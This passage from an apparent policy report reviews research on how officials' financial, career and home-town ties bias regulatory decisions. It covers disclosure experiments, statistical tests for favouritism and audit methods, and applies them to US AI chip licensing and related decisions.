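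Competing ties may cancel out, since a vote that helps one client hurts another. Or perhaps the specialists whom every company wants to hire are the most independent, because they depend less on any one client. Pham-Kanter's data cannot distinguish these explanations. The data also cannot rule out that sponsors recruit people who already favor their drugs, in which case the opinion came before the payment. This objection applies especially to the result for advisory boards.

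The finding is useful for judging AI officials, but competing interests can cancel out only when the decision is between competitors. An official who owns shares in a single chip designer has a clear reason to favour its application over a competitor's, while one with shares in all the chip designers has much less reason to. Both would still gain from a looser rule for the whole industry. David Sacks's hundreds of technology investments might have made him fairly neutral between start-ups but still given him a reason to want light regulation of AI.

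A financial tie may also begin after the vote. *Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), an investigation for the journal *Science*, looked at 107 doctors who had voted on FDA committees. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in income or research funding from the makers of drugs their committees had backed, or from competitors. Companies may have been paying for expertise, and the figures do not show that anyone voted differently in the hope of money. But a disclosure form completed before the meeting would not have listed these payments.

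### The revolving door

Research on people who move between government and the industry it regulates points in both directions.

Patent examiners provide some of the clearest evidence of leniency. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also granted more to other firms that might have hired them, particularly in years when those firms were recruiting. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications. This counts against the information channel, because examiners who knew a firm better should have granted it better patents.

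Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, seem to respond differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers who had worked on civil cases about misleading company accounts. Overall, the prospect of a job at a private law firm was associated with more aggressive enforcement, apparently because it gave the lawyers a reason to show their skill. This agrees with the study of American bank supervisors, which found that examiners were stricter in states where more of them later found jobs in finance.

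A likely reason for the difference is that potential employers see more of an SEC lawyer's work than a patent examiner's. An SEC lawyer argues against some of the best defence lawyers in the country, who may want to hire a formidable opponent. A patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions that attract little attention, and a firm is more likely to notice a granted patent than a rigorous refusal.

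People who have left government bring their new employers both expertise and contacts. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell by 24 percent when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients must have been paying a good deal for access to the senator.

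Tariff exclusions followed the same pattern. Fotak and colleagues found that companies were more likely to win an exclusion if they hired lobbyists who had worked, or would later work, in the Trump administration. Having a director who had once worked in the federal government made no clear difference. Connections to the people in power at the time seem to have helped more than general government experience.

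Officials who handle AI chip licences work in conditions more like a patent examiner's than an SEC lawyer's. Their individual decisions are confidential, so a future employer would have few ways to learn that an official had been tough and competent. But a company that received its licence quickly would know how the official had treated it, and might remember that when hiring.

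## Does disclosing a conflict of interest reduce bias or expose it?

Disclosure is the usual remedy for ties like these. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah noted in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. An official who has to declare an interest might behave better, and colleagues who know about the interest might give the official's advice less weight. Disclosure could also help by leaving a record that investigators can compare with the official's decisions.

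In experiments, people rarely discount biased advice enough, but advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often avoid it when they can. Researchers have used records to find suspicious patterns, though the most useful records contain details that a US disclosure form leaves out.

### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosure, in which 147 students played a guessing game as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggestion for an estimator to read before guessing.

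In one version of the game, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, they had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the guess was above the true value. Estimators in one of these two versions did not know about the conflict, while in the other, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion explained it.

Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title also describes the experiment and gives these averages. The true average value of the jars was $18.16.

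| | No conflict | Secret conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

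Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had gone up by $4. Their errors grew and they earned less. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically clear, but the increase in discounting was not, and the fall in earnings was borderline.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned of the conflict, an effect known as moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

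Listeners, meanwhile, find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In a related test, Cain and a colleague asked 112 students about quantities such as the US population, after showing them a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. They warned some students that the person who supplied the figure wanted a high or low answer. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

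One weakness of the coin game was that people tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right even though individual guesses were further off. Cain and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of real houses and had much more information to go on. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers' average suggestion was about $204,500 without a conflict, $236,000 with a secret one and $255,000 with a disclosed one. Estimators now discounted the disclosed advice significantly more, which tended to make them more accurate, but the advisers had again raised their suggestions.

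Results from other experiments differ on how often disclosure backfires. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discussed experiments in which feedback, penalties or social norms reduced the harm. They argued that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped design the original experiment, so he is not a neutral judge, but the argument is relevant to officials, who may favour a company without realising it.

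The participants were strangers playing for a few dollars, whereas an official has a career to lose. Discounting advice also requires being free to ignore it. The departments that jointly review a chip licence could give less weight to the opinion of someone with shares in the applicant, but a company refused a licence is bound by the decision even if the official disclosed a conflict.

### When advisers can avoid the conflict

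The advisers in these experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can. In their game, an adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. The advisee saw only nine dots and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within 10.

Sah and Loewenstein first gave every adviser a conflict, as in the coin game. Advisers earned $5 if the advisee's guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Their advice was on average 29 dots too high when the conflict was secret and 92 too high when they had to disclose it. Advisees trusted their advisers less after disclosure, but their own guesses were much worse, at 100 dots too high instead of 14. The experiment therefore reproduced the original result with a different task and with members of the public instead of students.

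In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a deal that paid them $10 if the advisee's guess was at least 100 dots too high and one that paid $5 if the guess was accurate. When the choice was secret, 63 percent took the conflicted deal, but only 33 percent did when they had to disclose it. The average advice was 62 dots too high when the choice was secret and 8 dots too high when it was disclosed, and the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent. Advisers who refused the conflicted deal earned less on average, and about three-quarters of them gave an ethical reason for refusing.

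A third experiment, with 248 pairs, confirmed this. Thirty-nine percent of advisers accepted a secret conflict, compared with 16 percent who accepted one they had to disclose. When disclosure was voluntary, 24 percent accepted the conflict, and every adviser without one told the advisee so. Voluntary disclosure may work less well in ordinary life, where people often don't notice silence, because the experimenters told advisees whenever an adviser had chosen to stay silent. Sah and Loewenstein pointed out, for example, that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews.

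The field evidence they cited is weaker. After the District of Columbia made drug companies disclose their marketing costs, their marketing spending, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010. Doctors may have refused gifts or companies may have stopped offering them, but the recession may also have reduced budgets. Many American teaching hospitals also tightened their conflict-of-interest rules after a medical students' association began grading them.

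These results suggest that disclosure will do more to prevent bias from AI officials' shareholdings than from their home-town ties. An official can sell shares in a chip company, and is more likely to if the public would otherwise see them. Maria Keller, the imaginary licensing official, cannot change where she grew up, but if she had to declare it, she could step aside from the application by Alder, her home-town company. If she kept the case, she might feel that the declaration had dealt with the problem and give Alder the benefit of the doubt. Nobody seems to have tested this effect with place-based ties.

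Her junior colleagues might not correct for it either. Sah and Loewenstein described earlier research in which disclosure reduced people's trust in advice but increased the pressure they felt to follow it. Rejecting advice from someone who has just declared an interest can look like accusing them of bias.

### What a US disclosure form contains

Senior US officials file the Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* when they take office, every year after that, and when they leave. Its nine parts cover matters such as outside jobs, assets, income, debts and gifts. Staff who process licence applications are mostly too junior to file it. Those who must disclose their finances usually use a confidential form, so the public would probably never see Keller's.

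The public form gives the value of each asset as a range. The lower ranges in the Office of Government Ethics' official guide, *OGE Form 278e*, include $1,001 to $15,000 and $15,001 to $50,000. Higher ranges are much wider, such as $5 million to $25 million. Because the legal limit on shareholdings is also $15,000, a reader can usually tell whether an official is above it, but not how much the official could gain from a decision.

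Disclosures of private funds are harder to interpret. Officials with a stake in a venture capital fund normally have to list the companies it owns. But if the fund is an "excepted investment fund" (roughly, it has many investors and the official does not control it), they can report it on a single line without naming the companies. According to the guide, venture funds like those in its examples rarely qualify.

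People who run such funds often also have carried interest, which is a share of the profits. If they cannot work out its value, they leave the value blank on the form and describe the terms. One example in the guide is 20 percent of profits above a 6 percent return. If a $100 million fund with these terms made a 30 percent profit, the official would receive 20 percent of $24 million, or $4.8 million, but would receive nothing if the fund made 5 percent. An official with carried interest in an AI fund may have a large financial stake in a decision even though the form gives no value for it.

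The annual report gives year-end asset values and normally comes out months later. Officials must report most share purchases and sales separately within 45 days, which makes it easier to compare the dates of trades and decisions.

The form has no questions about birthplace, friendships or political donations. Election records list donations, and a biography may give a birthplace, but friendships usually leave no public record. The form covers recent jobs and any future job for which the official already has an agreement with the employer, but not a job the official only hopes to get.

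Detailed rules can also encourage people to arrange their affairs so that they have nothing to report. Cain argued that people sometimes do this even when it costs them money.

### Matching a filing to a decision

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department has offered federal land for data centres, is a useful example because reporters had both his financial disclosures and his schedules. ProPublica reported an estimate of his AI investments in which the top figure is more than three times the bottom one, because such estimates add up ranges. For example, ten holdings listed at $1 million to $5 million each could be worth anywhere from $10 million to $50 million in total. Burgum also sold AI investments in 2025, with gains of between $2.5 million and $15.1 million.

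In June 2025, Burgum had dinner in Washington with a delegation from the United Arab Emirates that included the country's AI lead. Several months later, he signed a memorandum with the delegation promising to work together to deploy AI. Disclosure forms do not list such meetings, but his schedules, compiled by a campaign group, show more than 20 meetings with companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet between January and November 2025.

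These records show that Burgum had money in the AI industry while he was promoting it. To connect his investments to the memorandum, an investigator would have to find a company on his form that stood to gain from the memorandum, and ProPublica did not name one. A rise in the value of his holdings would prove little, because AI companies were generally rising in value. The department denies that his investments influence his decisions.

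A data-centre permit would be easier to match to Burgum's disclosure form, because it names the applicant. If the form listed that applicant and he personally approved the permit, the form would be good evidence that he had a financial interest. To show that the interest had changed his decision, an investigator would also have to know how he treated similar applicants in which he had no stake.

For chip licences and early access to frontier models, even the first step is usually impossible, because the government keeps the decisions secret.

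### Asset declarations in India

A single filing rarely shows whether an official has profited from a decision. If thousands of officials file repeatedly, researchers can at least see whether people with more power get richer faster. India has required election candidates to declare their assets and debts since 2003.

*The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compares state politicians who won elections with those who came second. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percent a year faster. Over a five-year term, that would leave a winner 16 to 28 percent richer than a runner-up who started with the same assets. The gap also appeared in close elections, where the winner and the runner-up were probably similar in ability and wealth. It was larger for ministers and in more corrupt states, which suggests that some winners were profiting improperly from office. But the politicians'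 asset declarations do not show who paid them or what the payers received.

Chaudhary and Yuan (2021), in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, studied civil servants, whose position is closer to a licensing official's. They matched more than 31,000 property declarations from over 5,100 members of India's elite civil service with the officials' careers from 2012 to 2020. After an official moved to an influential ministry, such as finance or urban development, the value of their land and buildings grew about 10 percent a year faster than it otherwise would have. The effect was larger in ministries and states with more bribery. Promotions, pay rises and local property prices did not explain it.

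After officials moved to a ministry known for bribery, the number of properties they owned rose 2.7 times as much for those working in their home state as for those working elsewhere. Officials have little say over which state they serve in, so those at home were probably not unusually corrupt to begin with. However, the declarations cover only land and buildings. Officials may prefer to buy property in their home state, and those posted elsewhere may put similar sums into assets that the declarations omit.

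This kind of study would be difficult with US forms because they report values in ranges. An investment worth $1.2 million that grew by 10 percent a year would stay in the $1 million to $5 million range for about 15 years. The US disclosure regulation, in the copy on CustomsMobile, also exempts an official's own home.

### Subsidies to home-town companies in China

Researchers can also look for bias in records of the decisions themselves. Chinese companies listed on a stock exchange publish the government subsidies they receive and describe each payment. Some descriptions name a project and a timeline, while others contain only a phrase such as "Government Subsidy".

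Jiang's *Corruption and the Allocation of Subsidies in China* studied cities where the mayor or party secretary was a native of the city. From 2009 to 2012, companies in these cities received 16.8 percent more in subsidies than similar companies elsewhere. The central government then sent anti-corruption inspectors to every province between 2013 and 2015, some earlier than others. After they arrived, the average payment in the native leaders' cities fell by 20.2 percent relative to payments in other cities.

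The cuts fell mainly on vaguely described payments. Payments with descriptions shorter than the average of about 15 Chinese characters fell by 25.1 percent, while those with longer descriptions, or that named a specific programme, did not fall by a statistically significant amount. This counts against the explanation that native leaders favoured local companies because they knew them better, since that would have given them little reason to concentrate the cuts on vaguely described payments.

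A vague description does not prove corruption, though, and nervous officials may have cancelled deserving payments that were hard to justify on paper. A statistically significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in the other also do not prove that the groups differed. In an earlier version of the paper, Jiang found that the companies' productivity stayed much the same after the cuts, while in the later version it rose. Either result suggests that the extra subsidies had done little good.

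The average cut was larger than necessary to remove the home-town advantage. Taking 20.2 percent off a payment that was 16.8 percent above normal leaves it about 7 percent below normal. The estimates are not precise enough to establish that native leaders overcorrected, but some leaders may have treated home-town companies more harshly to look fair.

Companies had published the descriptions for years without ending the favouritism. It declined when inspectors who could punish officials began to examine the payments. The descriptions may still have helped by giving officials a reason to keep the payments they could explain. A published list of the companies with early access to frontier models would have the same weakness if the only reason beside each name were "secure innovation", one of the two purposes in the president's order.

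In the American tariff exclusions, too, publicity may not have been enough to prevent favouritism. Donations and decisions were both public. Because investors had partly anticipated the approvals, Fotak and colleagues concluded that officials can sell political favours openly. Their estimate of each company's chances of approval also included the official criteria, so investors may have been predicting merit as well as connections. But the programme had no effective outside oversight, so even investors who had spotted favouritism could do little except trade on it.

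## How can bias be detected when there are only a few decisions?

Fotak and colleagues could test the tariff exclusions for favouritism because they had 7,015 applications to compare. Anyone testing the choice of trusted partners for frontier models would have only 28 messages to AI labs, and the White House would have to release them first. There are more chip licences, but the applications are confidential, so only someone inside the government, such as an inspector general, could compare them fully.

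Researchers can look for bias in several ways, but each depends on an assumption that can fail, and most need more decisions than AI regulators have made. When there are only a handful of decisions, an investigator usually learns more by examining each one closely.

### Comparing approval rates

The simplest method is to compare the approval rates of tied and untied applicants, after allowing for other differences between them. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, call this a benchmark test and explain its weakness with bank loans. A researcher can allow for income, savings and credit score, but the bank may know something about the applicants that the researcher does not. For chip licences, the researcher might allow for the type of chip, the quantity, the destination and the customers. If companies from Maria Keller's home town kept better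 stock records, and the researcher had no data on those records, their higher approval rate would look like favouritism.

Adding controls can also hide a real bias. Suppose Keller, the imaginary licensing official, scores each applicant's security herself and is generous to Alder, the company from her home town. A researcher who compares Alder only with companies that got the same score will miss the favour, because the score already includes it.

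Another method is to follow the same applicant through a change of official, as Chu and colleagues did with Chinese auditors. This controls for the applicant's permanent traits, including those the researcher cannot observe. It assumes that the timing of the change is unrelated to the applicant and that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. A change of president would usually violate the second assumption, since new officials bring new policies. Tracking companies without ties over the same period helps, provided the new policies affect tied and untied companies alike.

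Researchers can also look for near-identical applications that got different answers, as Fotak and colleagues did with tariff requests for the same product. For chips, these might be two requests to send the same model to the same country in the same month. Overworked officials are sometimes inconsistent by accident, so the researcher has to check whether the company with ties usually gets the better answer. Six pairs that all favour the same side are the fewest that could be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The probability of this happening by chance is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3 percent, compared with about 6 percent for five pairs.

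Random assignment is the most convincing method, but the agency has to cooperate. If it assigns applications at random, the companies that get a reviewer with a tie will be similar, on average, to those that don't. The method assumes that nobody swaps applications afterwards and that the reviewer has real influence over the result. It also compares reviewers with one another, so it misses any bias they all share. If every reviewer wants to please the president, a donor to the president's campaign will do equally well whoever reviews the application.

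None of these comparisons can fully separate favouritism from the information channel. For that, the researcher needs to know what happened after approval.

### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to detect discrimination in lending. If a bank accepts only exceptionally reliable applicants from a minority, those who get loans should repay them more often than other borrowers. A researcher can apply the same idea to licences by comparing how many chips tied and untied companies lose after approval. The researcher does not need to know everything the official knew about each applicant, which avoids the main problem with comparing approval rates.

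The outcome test can still mislead when the groups differ in risk. Suppose Keller approves any company whose chance of losing chips to smugglers is below 10 percent, wherever it comes from. Every applicant from elsewhere has a 2 percent risk. Half of the home-town applicants have a 2 percent risk and half have an 8 percent risk. Keller correctly approves them all. On average, 5 percent of the home-town companies then lose chips, compared with 2 percent of the others, so the test wrongly suggests favouritism.

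The same problem can hide real favouritism. Suppose Keller approves ten companies from her home town. Nine have a 1 percent risk and the tenth has a 15 percent risk. She would have refused a company without ties to her at that risk. The average risk of the ten is 2.4 percent, so if the companies she approves without ties average 5 percent, the home-town companies look safer.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that this problem arises in practice as well as in theory. In their study of 4.5 million North Carolina traffic stops, the outcome test can give misleading results about which drivers the police search too readily. Their remedy, the threshold test, uses a statistical model to estimate the standard officials apply to each group. However, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of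 Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that the estimates depend partly on the form of the model.

A different remedy is to look only at borderline cases, where the official could have decided either way. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* explains the logic of this approach. If applications are assigned at random, a strict reviewer and a lenient one get similar piles, and the companies that only the lenient one would approve are the borderline cases.

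Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler method, which combines the benchmark test and the outcome test. Suppose officials approve tied companies more often than untied ones, and the approved tied companies also cause more harm. Gaebler and Goel proved that, under one assumption, the officials must have applied a looser standard to the tied companies.

The proof has two cases. If tied applicants are riskier as a group, a fair official would approve fewer of them, so a higher approval rate shows favouritism. If they are safer as a group, those a fair official approved would cause less harm, so greater harm shows favouritism. A researcher who finds both a higher approval rate and greater harm can therefore infer favouritism without knowing which case is true. The combined test would not flag Keller in the example where she approved everyone, because the two approval rates were equal.

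The assumption is that, as the risk of applicants rises, the proportion with ties steadily rises or steadily falls. Gaebler and Goel found that equivalent conditions held approximately for racial groups in data on lending, education and criminal justice. The assumption can fail when officials find it easier to tell safe applicants from risky ones in one group than in the other. This is a serious problem for research on ties, because the information channel implies that difference. Simoiu and colleagues constructed an example in which this difference makes both tests indicate bias in the wrong direction. An official who knew home-town companies well could favour them and still approve a smaller share of them than of other companies, and those approved could cause less harm.

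Researchers also have to decide what counts as harm. *On Outcome Tests of Bias* explains that they must first specify what an unbiased official would be trying to achieve and what that official would know at the time. For chip licences, the loss of chips to a forbidden user is a reasonable harm to measure, though it may stay hidden for years. Early access to frontier models is harder to judge because it is not obvious how to measure "secure innovation".

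### How many decisions are enough?

A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed to detect a difference between two approval rates. In the version that Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, uses for medical studies, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of decisions in each group and p₁ and p₂ are the true approval rates. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 0.84 comes from wanting statistical power of 80 percent. Together they contribute a factor of about 7.85.

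Suppose officials approve 70 percent of tied applicants and 50 percent of untied ones. The formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.20² ≈ 90

so a researcher would need about 90 decisions in each group, or 180 in total. The effect of Republican contributions in the tariff study was much smaller, at 3.94 percentage points (from 14.6 to about 18.5 percent). To detect a gap of that size between two groups, a researcher would need

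n = 7.85 × (0.151 + 0.125) / 0.0394² ≈ 1,400

decisions in each. The table adds some other comparisons from the same formula, including two for the outcome test.

| Difference to detect | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Approval rates of 70% and 50% | About 90 |
| Approval rates of 60% and 50% | About 385 |
| Approval rates of 18.5% and 14.6% | About 1,400 |
| Chips lost after 10% and 5% of approvals | About 430 |
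| Chips lost after 2% and 1% of approvals | About 2,300 |

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) note in *Statistical primer* that halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. The outcome test needs an especially large number because serious harm is rare and the test counts only approved applicants.

Real studies would need more decisions than this. The formula assumes that each decision is independent, but ten licences that one official gives to one company provide less information than ten licences for different companies. It also assumes equal numbers of tied and untied applicants, but tied applicants may be scarce. Adding untied applicants helps, but even with an unlimited number of them, a researcher would need at least 40 decisions on tied applicants to distinguish 70 percent from 50.

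For very small groups the formula is unreliable, and Gan recommends exact methods such as Fisher's exact test, which counts possibilities directly. Suppose five tied and five untied developers apply for an exemption, and the agency approves all five tied developers but only one of the others. If ties made no difference, any six of the ten would have been equally likely to succeed. There are 210 ways to choose six developers from ten. Five of these include all the tied developers and one untied, and another five are just as lopsided in the other direction. The probability of a result this uneven is therefore

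p = (5 + 5) / 210 ≈ 0.048

which is just below the 5 percent limit. If the agency had approved one more untied developer, there would be 120 ways to choose the seven successful ones, and 20 of them would be at least this uneven:

p = (10 + 10) / 120 ≈ 0.17

A single decision thus moves the result from statistically significant to nowhere near it.

With ten developers, the test has very little power. If officials approved 90 percent of tied developers and 30 percent of untied ones, an enormous bias, the test would detect it only about 37 percent of the time. If the rates were 70 and 50 percent, it would detect the bias about 4 percent of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the officials were fair. Gan points out that, in general, such a result does not show whether there is no effect or the sample is too small to detect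 one.

Testing for many kinds of ties also raises the risk of a false alarm. An investigator might check the same ten decisions for shared birthplaces, former jobs, shareholdings, donations and six other ties. With ten independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is as high as 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). Investigators should therefore decide which ties to look for before they see the decisions.

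When a large enough sample is not available, Hickey and colleagues suggest pooling data with other organisations or measuring a different outcome. Waiting time is a good candidate because it provides more information than a yes-or-no outcome. By Gan's figures, detecting a large difference in averages (0.8 of a standard deviation) requires only about 26 cases in each group. This number is only a rough guide because waiting times are often lopsided, with a few extremely long ones.

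### Delays, missing applicants and ties that everyone has

Officials can favour a company without changing whether it gets approval. A comparison of approval rates would show no difference between Alder and its competitor Birch, even though Birch could easily lose its customer because of its longer wait and extra conditions.

Delay in export licensing can be measured because the law sets a time limit for each stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days for its initial review, and other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to a committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting certain pauses, such as the time an applicant takes to answer questions.

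The official average wait for a US export license rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, a report for the US-China Business Council, an industry group. Many companies report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026, most of them large chip companies. According to its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent reported average waits of more than 180 days, and a third reported at least 300.

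Companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey, and chip exports are harder to judge than most. But an average of completed cases can also make an agency look faster than it is, because an application has no processing time until somebody decides it. In Zheng's survey, which also had 31 respondents, 31 percent had licence applications that had been pending for one to two years. A fair test for favouritism would include pending applications, for example by comparing the proportions of tied and untied applications still undecided after 90, 180 and 300 days.

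The researcher would also have to compare similar applications. In the CSIS survey, companies that named China as a main export market reported a median wait of 210 days, against 135 for the others. A tied company might therefore wait longer because it sells to China rather than because of its ties.

Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to learn the status of their applications. CSIS regards this as a disadvantage for smaller companies, which may not be able to afford such help. The survey does not show whether companies with well-connected lawyers also got faster decisions. A record of each lawyer's contacts and each application's dates would make that easy to check.

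Bias is harder to detect when some companies never apply. Imagine 20 tied and 20 untied companies, with ten strong cases and ten weak ones in each group. Officials would approve every tied company but only the strong untied ones. If the ten weak untied companies expect a refusal and don't apply, the approval rate is 100 percent in both groups, so comparing the rates doesn't reveal the favouritism. Some exporters surveyed by CSIS had given up on certain sales because they could not predict how long a licence would take.

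Leniency can also attract applicants. Small US oil refineries can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to exempt them from a rule on renewable fuel. Industry representatives told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the EPA's generosity in one year had led more refineries to apply afterwards. To allow for such effects, a researcher could list every company that might have applied and compare how many in each group received an exemption.

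A comparison needs some applicants without ties, and in AI there may be few, given how many political appointees have financial ties to the largest companies. When every applicant has some tie, researchers can measure how strong each tie is. Fotak and colleagues did this by using how much money a company gave instead of whether it gave. Researchers can also compare how the same company fares with officials who have a tie to it and with officials who don't.

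### Auditing individual cases

An auditor with access to the files can learn a lot from ten decisions, or even one. The auditor starts by establishing the order of events: who met whom, when the criteria changed and when the decision came. In the case of the steel and aluminium tariff exemptions, for example, Fotak and colleagues found no link between approvals and political contributions, but the department's inspector general found other reasons for concern.

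The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) reported that BIS changed an internal criterion within days of hearing from a company that objected to exemptions. The change was likely to lead to more rejections, and the auditors found no evidence that the companies seeking exemptions knew about the message or had a chance to respond. BIS also reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request, although the rules did not allow appeals. The auditors had no evidence that it reversed any.

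A sequence like this suggests bias, but the objector may have pointed out a real mistake. A record of the conversations could have helped establish which it was. The auditors examined more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested companies, and none had an official record of what the participants discussed.

The next step is to compare the advice of specialist staff with the final decision. For the refinery exemptions, the Energy Department scored each application and advised the EPA. GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022) compares that advice with the EPA's decisions. For 2018, the Energy Department recommended a full exemption for 10 refineries, a partial one for 21 and none for 5. The EPA originally gave full exemptions to 31, the same number as the full and partial recommendations combined. For 2019, the department recommended at least a partial exemption for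 31 of 32 refineries, but the EPA refused all 32.

The refusals for 2019 departed widely from the department's advice, but they don't suggest favouritism towards any refinery, because every refinery got the same answer. An auditor looking for bias should pay more attention to selective departures from staff advice, especially if they mostly help companies with ties. But staff advice is not always a reliable standard. GAO found that the Energy Department had no written guidance for scoring three measures that determined half of each recommendation.

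Auditors can then test decisions against the written criteria. In the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), auditors examined 115 of the 9,282 steel and aluminium requests that had drawn objections from American producers, choosing 100 at random and 15 by judgement. In 47 of the 115, staff had recommended a refusal even though the objecting producer had left out required information or given incomplete answers. The auditors also found that BIS had changed decision documents without recording why.

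Haste can cause errors of this kind as easily as bias can, so the auditor still has to check whether they tend to favour companies with ties, which these audits did not attempt. The method also requires criteria, and the White House has published none for selecting trusted partners. An auditor of that scheme would first have to ask officials what standard they had used, then check whether documents from the time supported their answer.

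The last step is to find a matched rival, a company with a similar application and no tie. Birch is a good match for Alder because both wanted the same restricted chips. The auditor should choose the rival before looking at how its application turned out, because the auditor could always find some company that did worse. If Keller says she trusted Alder's stock records, the auditor can check whether she looked at them and whether she offered Birch the same chance to prove its reliability. The auditor can also remove the names from both files and ask reviewers at a different agency which company they would approve.

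Case audits are biased if auditors open only the files that already look suspicious, because sloppy records and hurried decisions may be just as common among companies without ties to the decision-makers. With only ten or twenty decisions, auditors can avoid this bias by examining all of them in the same way.

### What a decision log would need

Most of these methods fail if officials did not keep records at the time. The EPA missed its 90-day deadline in 190 of the 214 refinery decisions that GAO examined. The agency blamed some of the delays on incomplete applications, but it had not recorded when each application became complete or, for most years, when the Energy Department's advice arrived. GAO had the dates of the advice for the 2018 applications and could show that the EPA took another 132 days on average after getting it, so incomplete applications could not be the whole explanation.

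A log for AI licences and exemptions would need at least these fields:

| Field | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Applicant, its owners, and its lawyers or lobbyists | Look for ties |
| Product, quantity, destination and users | Find a matched rival |
| Dates of submission, completion, each stage and each pause | Measure delay and see who caused it |
| Everyone who advised or decided, and how they got the case | Look for ties and check random assignment |
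| Declared interests, recusals and ethics waivers | Check whether officials followed the ethics rules |
| Criteria in force, with the date of and reason for any change | Test the decision against the rules of the time |
| Each department's recommendation | Find selective departures from staff advice |
| Meetings, calls and messages about the case, with their subjects | Reconstruct the sequence |
| Decision, conditions and reasons, including changes to drafts | Compare the treatment of different applicants |
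| Withdrawn applications and enquiries that went no further | Estimate who was put off applying |
| Later losses, violations or incidents | Run an outcome test |

Officials should not be able to alter old entries without leaving a trace. The Commerce Department's auditors recommended protecting the decision-tracking spreadsheets from unauthorised changes and requiring staff to document why they changed a decision memorandum.

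Parts of the log can stay confidential. CSIS suggested that an oversight body could check whether BIS meets its time limits without seeing the sensitive parts of any application. Searching for ties requires more access, because someone outside the licensing office has to see the names of the companies and officials together.

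## Have ties changed any AI decision so far?

Reporters, courts and legislators have examined a handful of disputed AI decisions in enough detail to allow a rough audit, though without the internal files. Three verdicts are possible. "Tie shown" means good evidence links the decision-makers to a company or its interests. "Opportunity shown" means someone with a tie also took part in the decision or had access to a person who did. "Influence shown" means the decision would probably have been different without the person with the tie.

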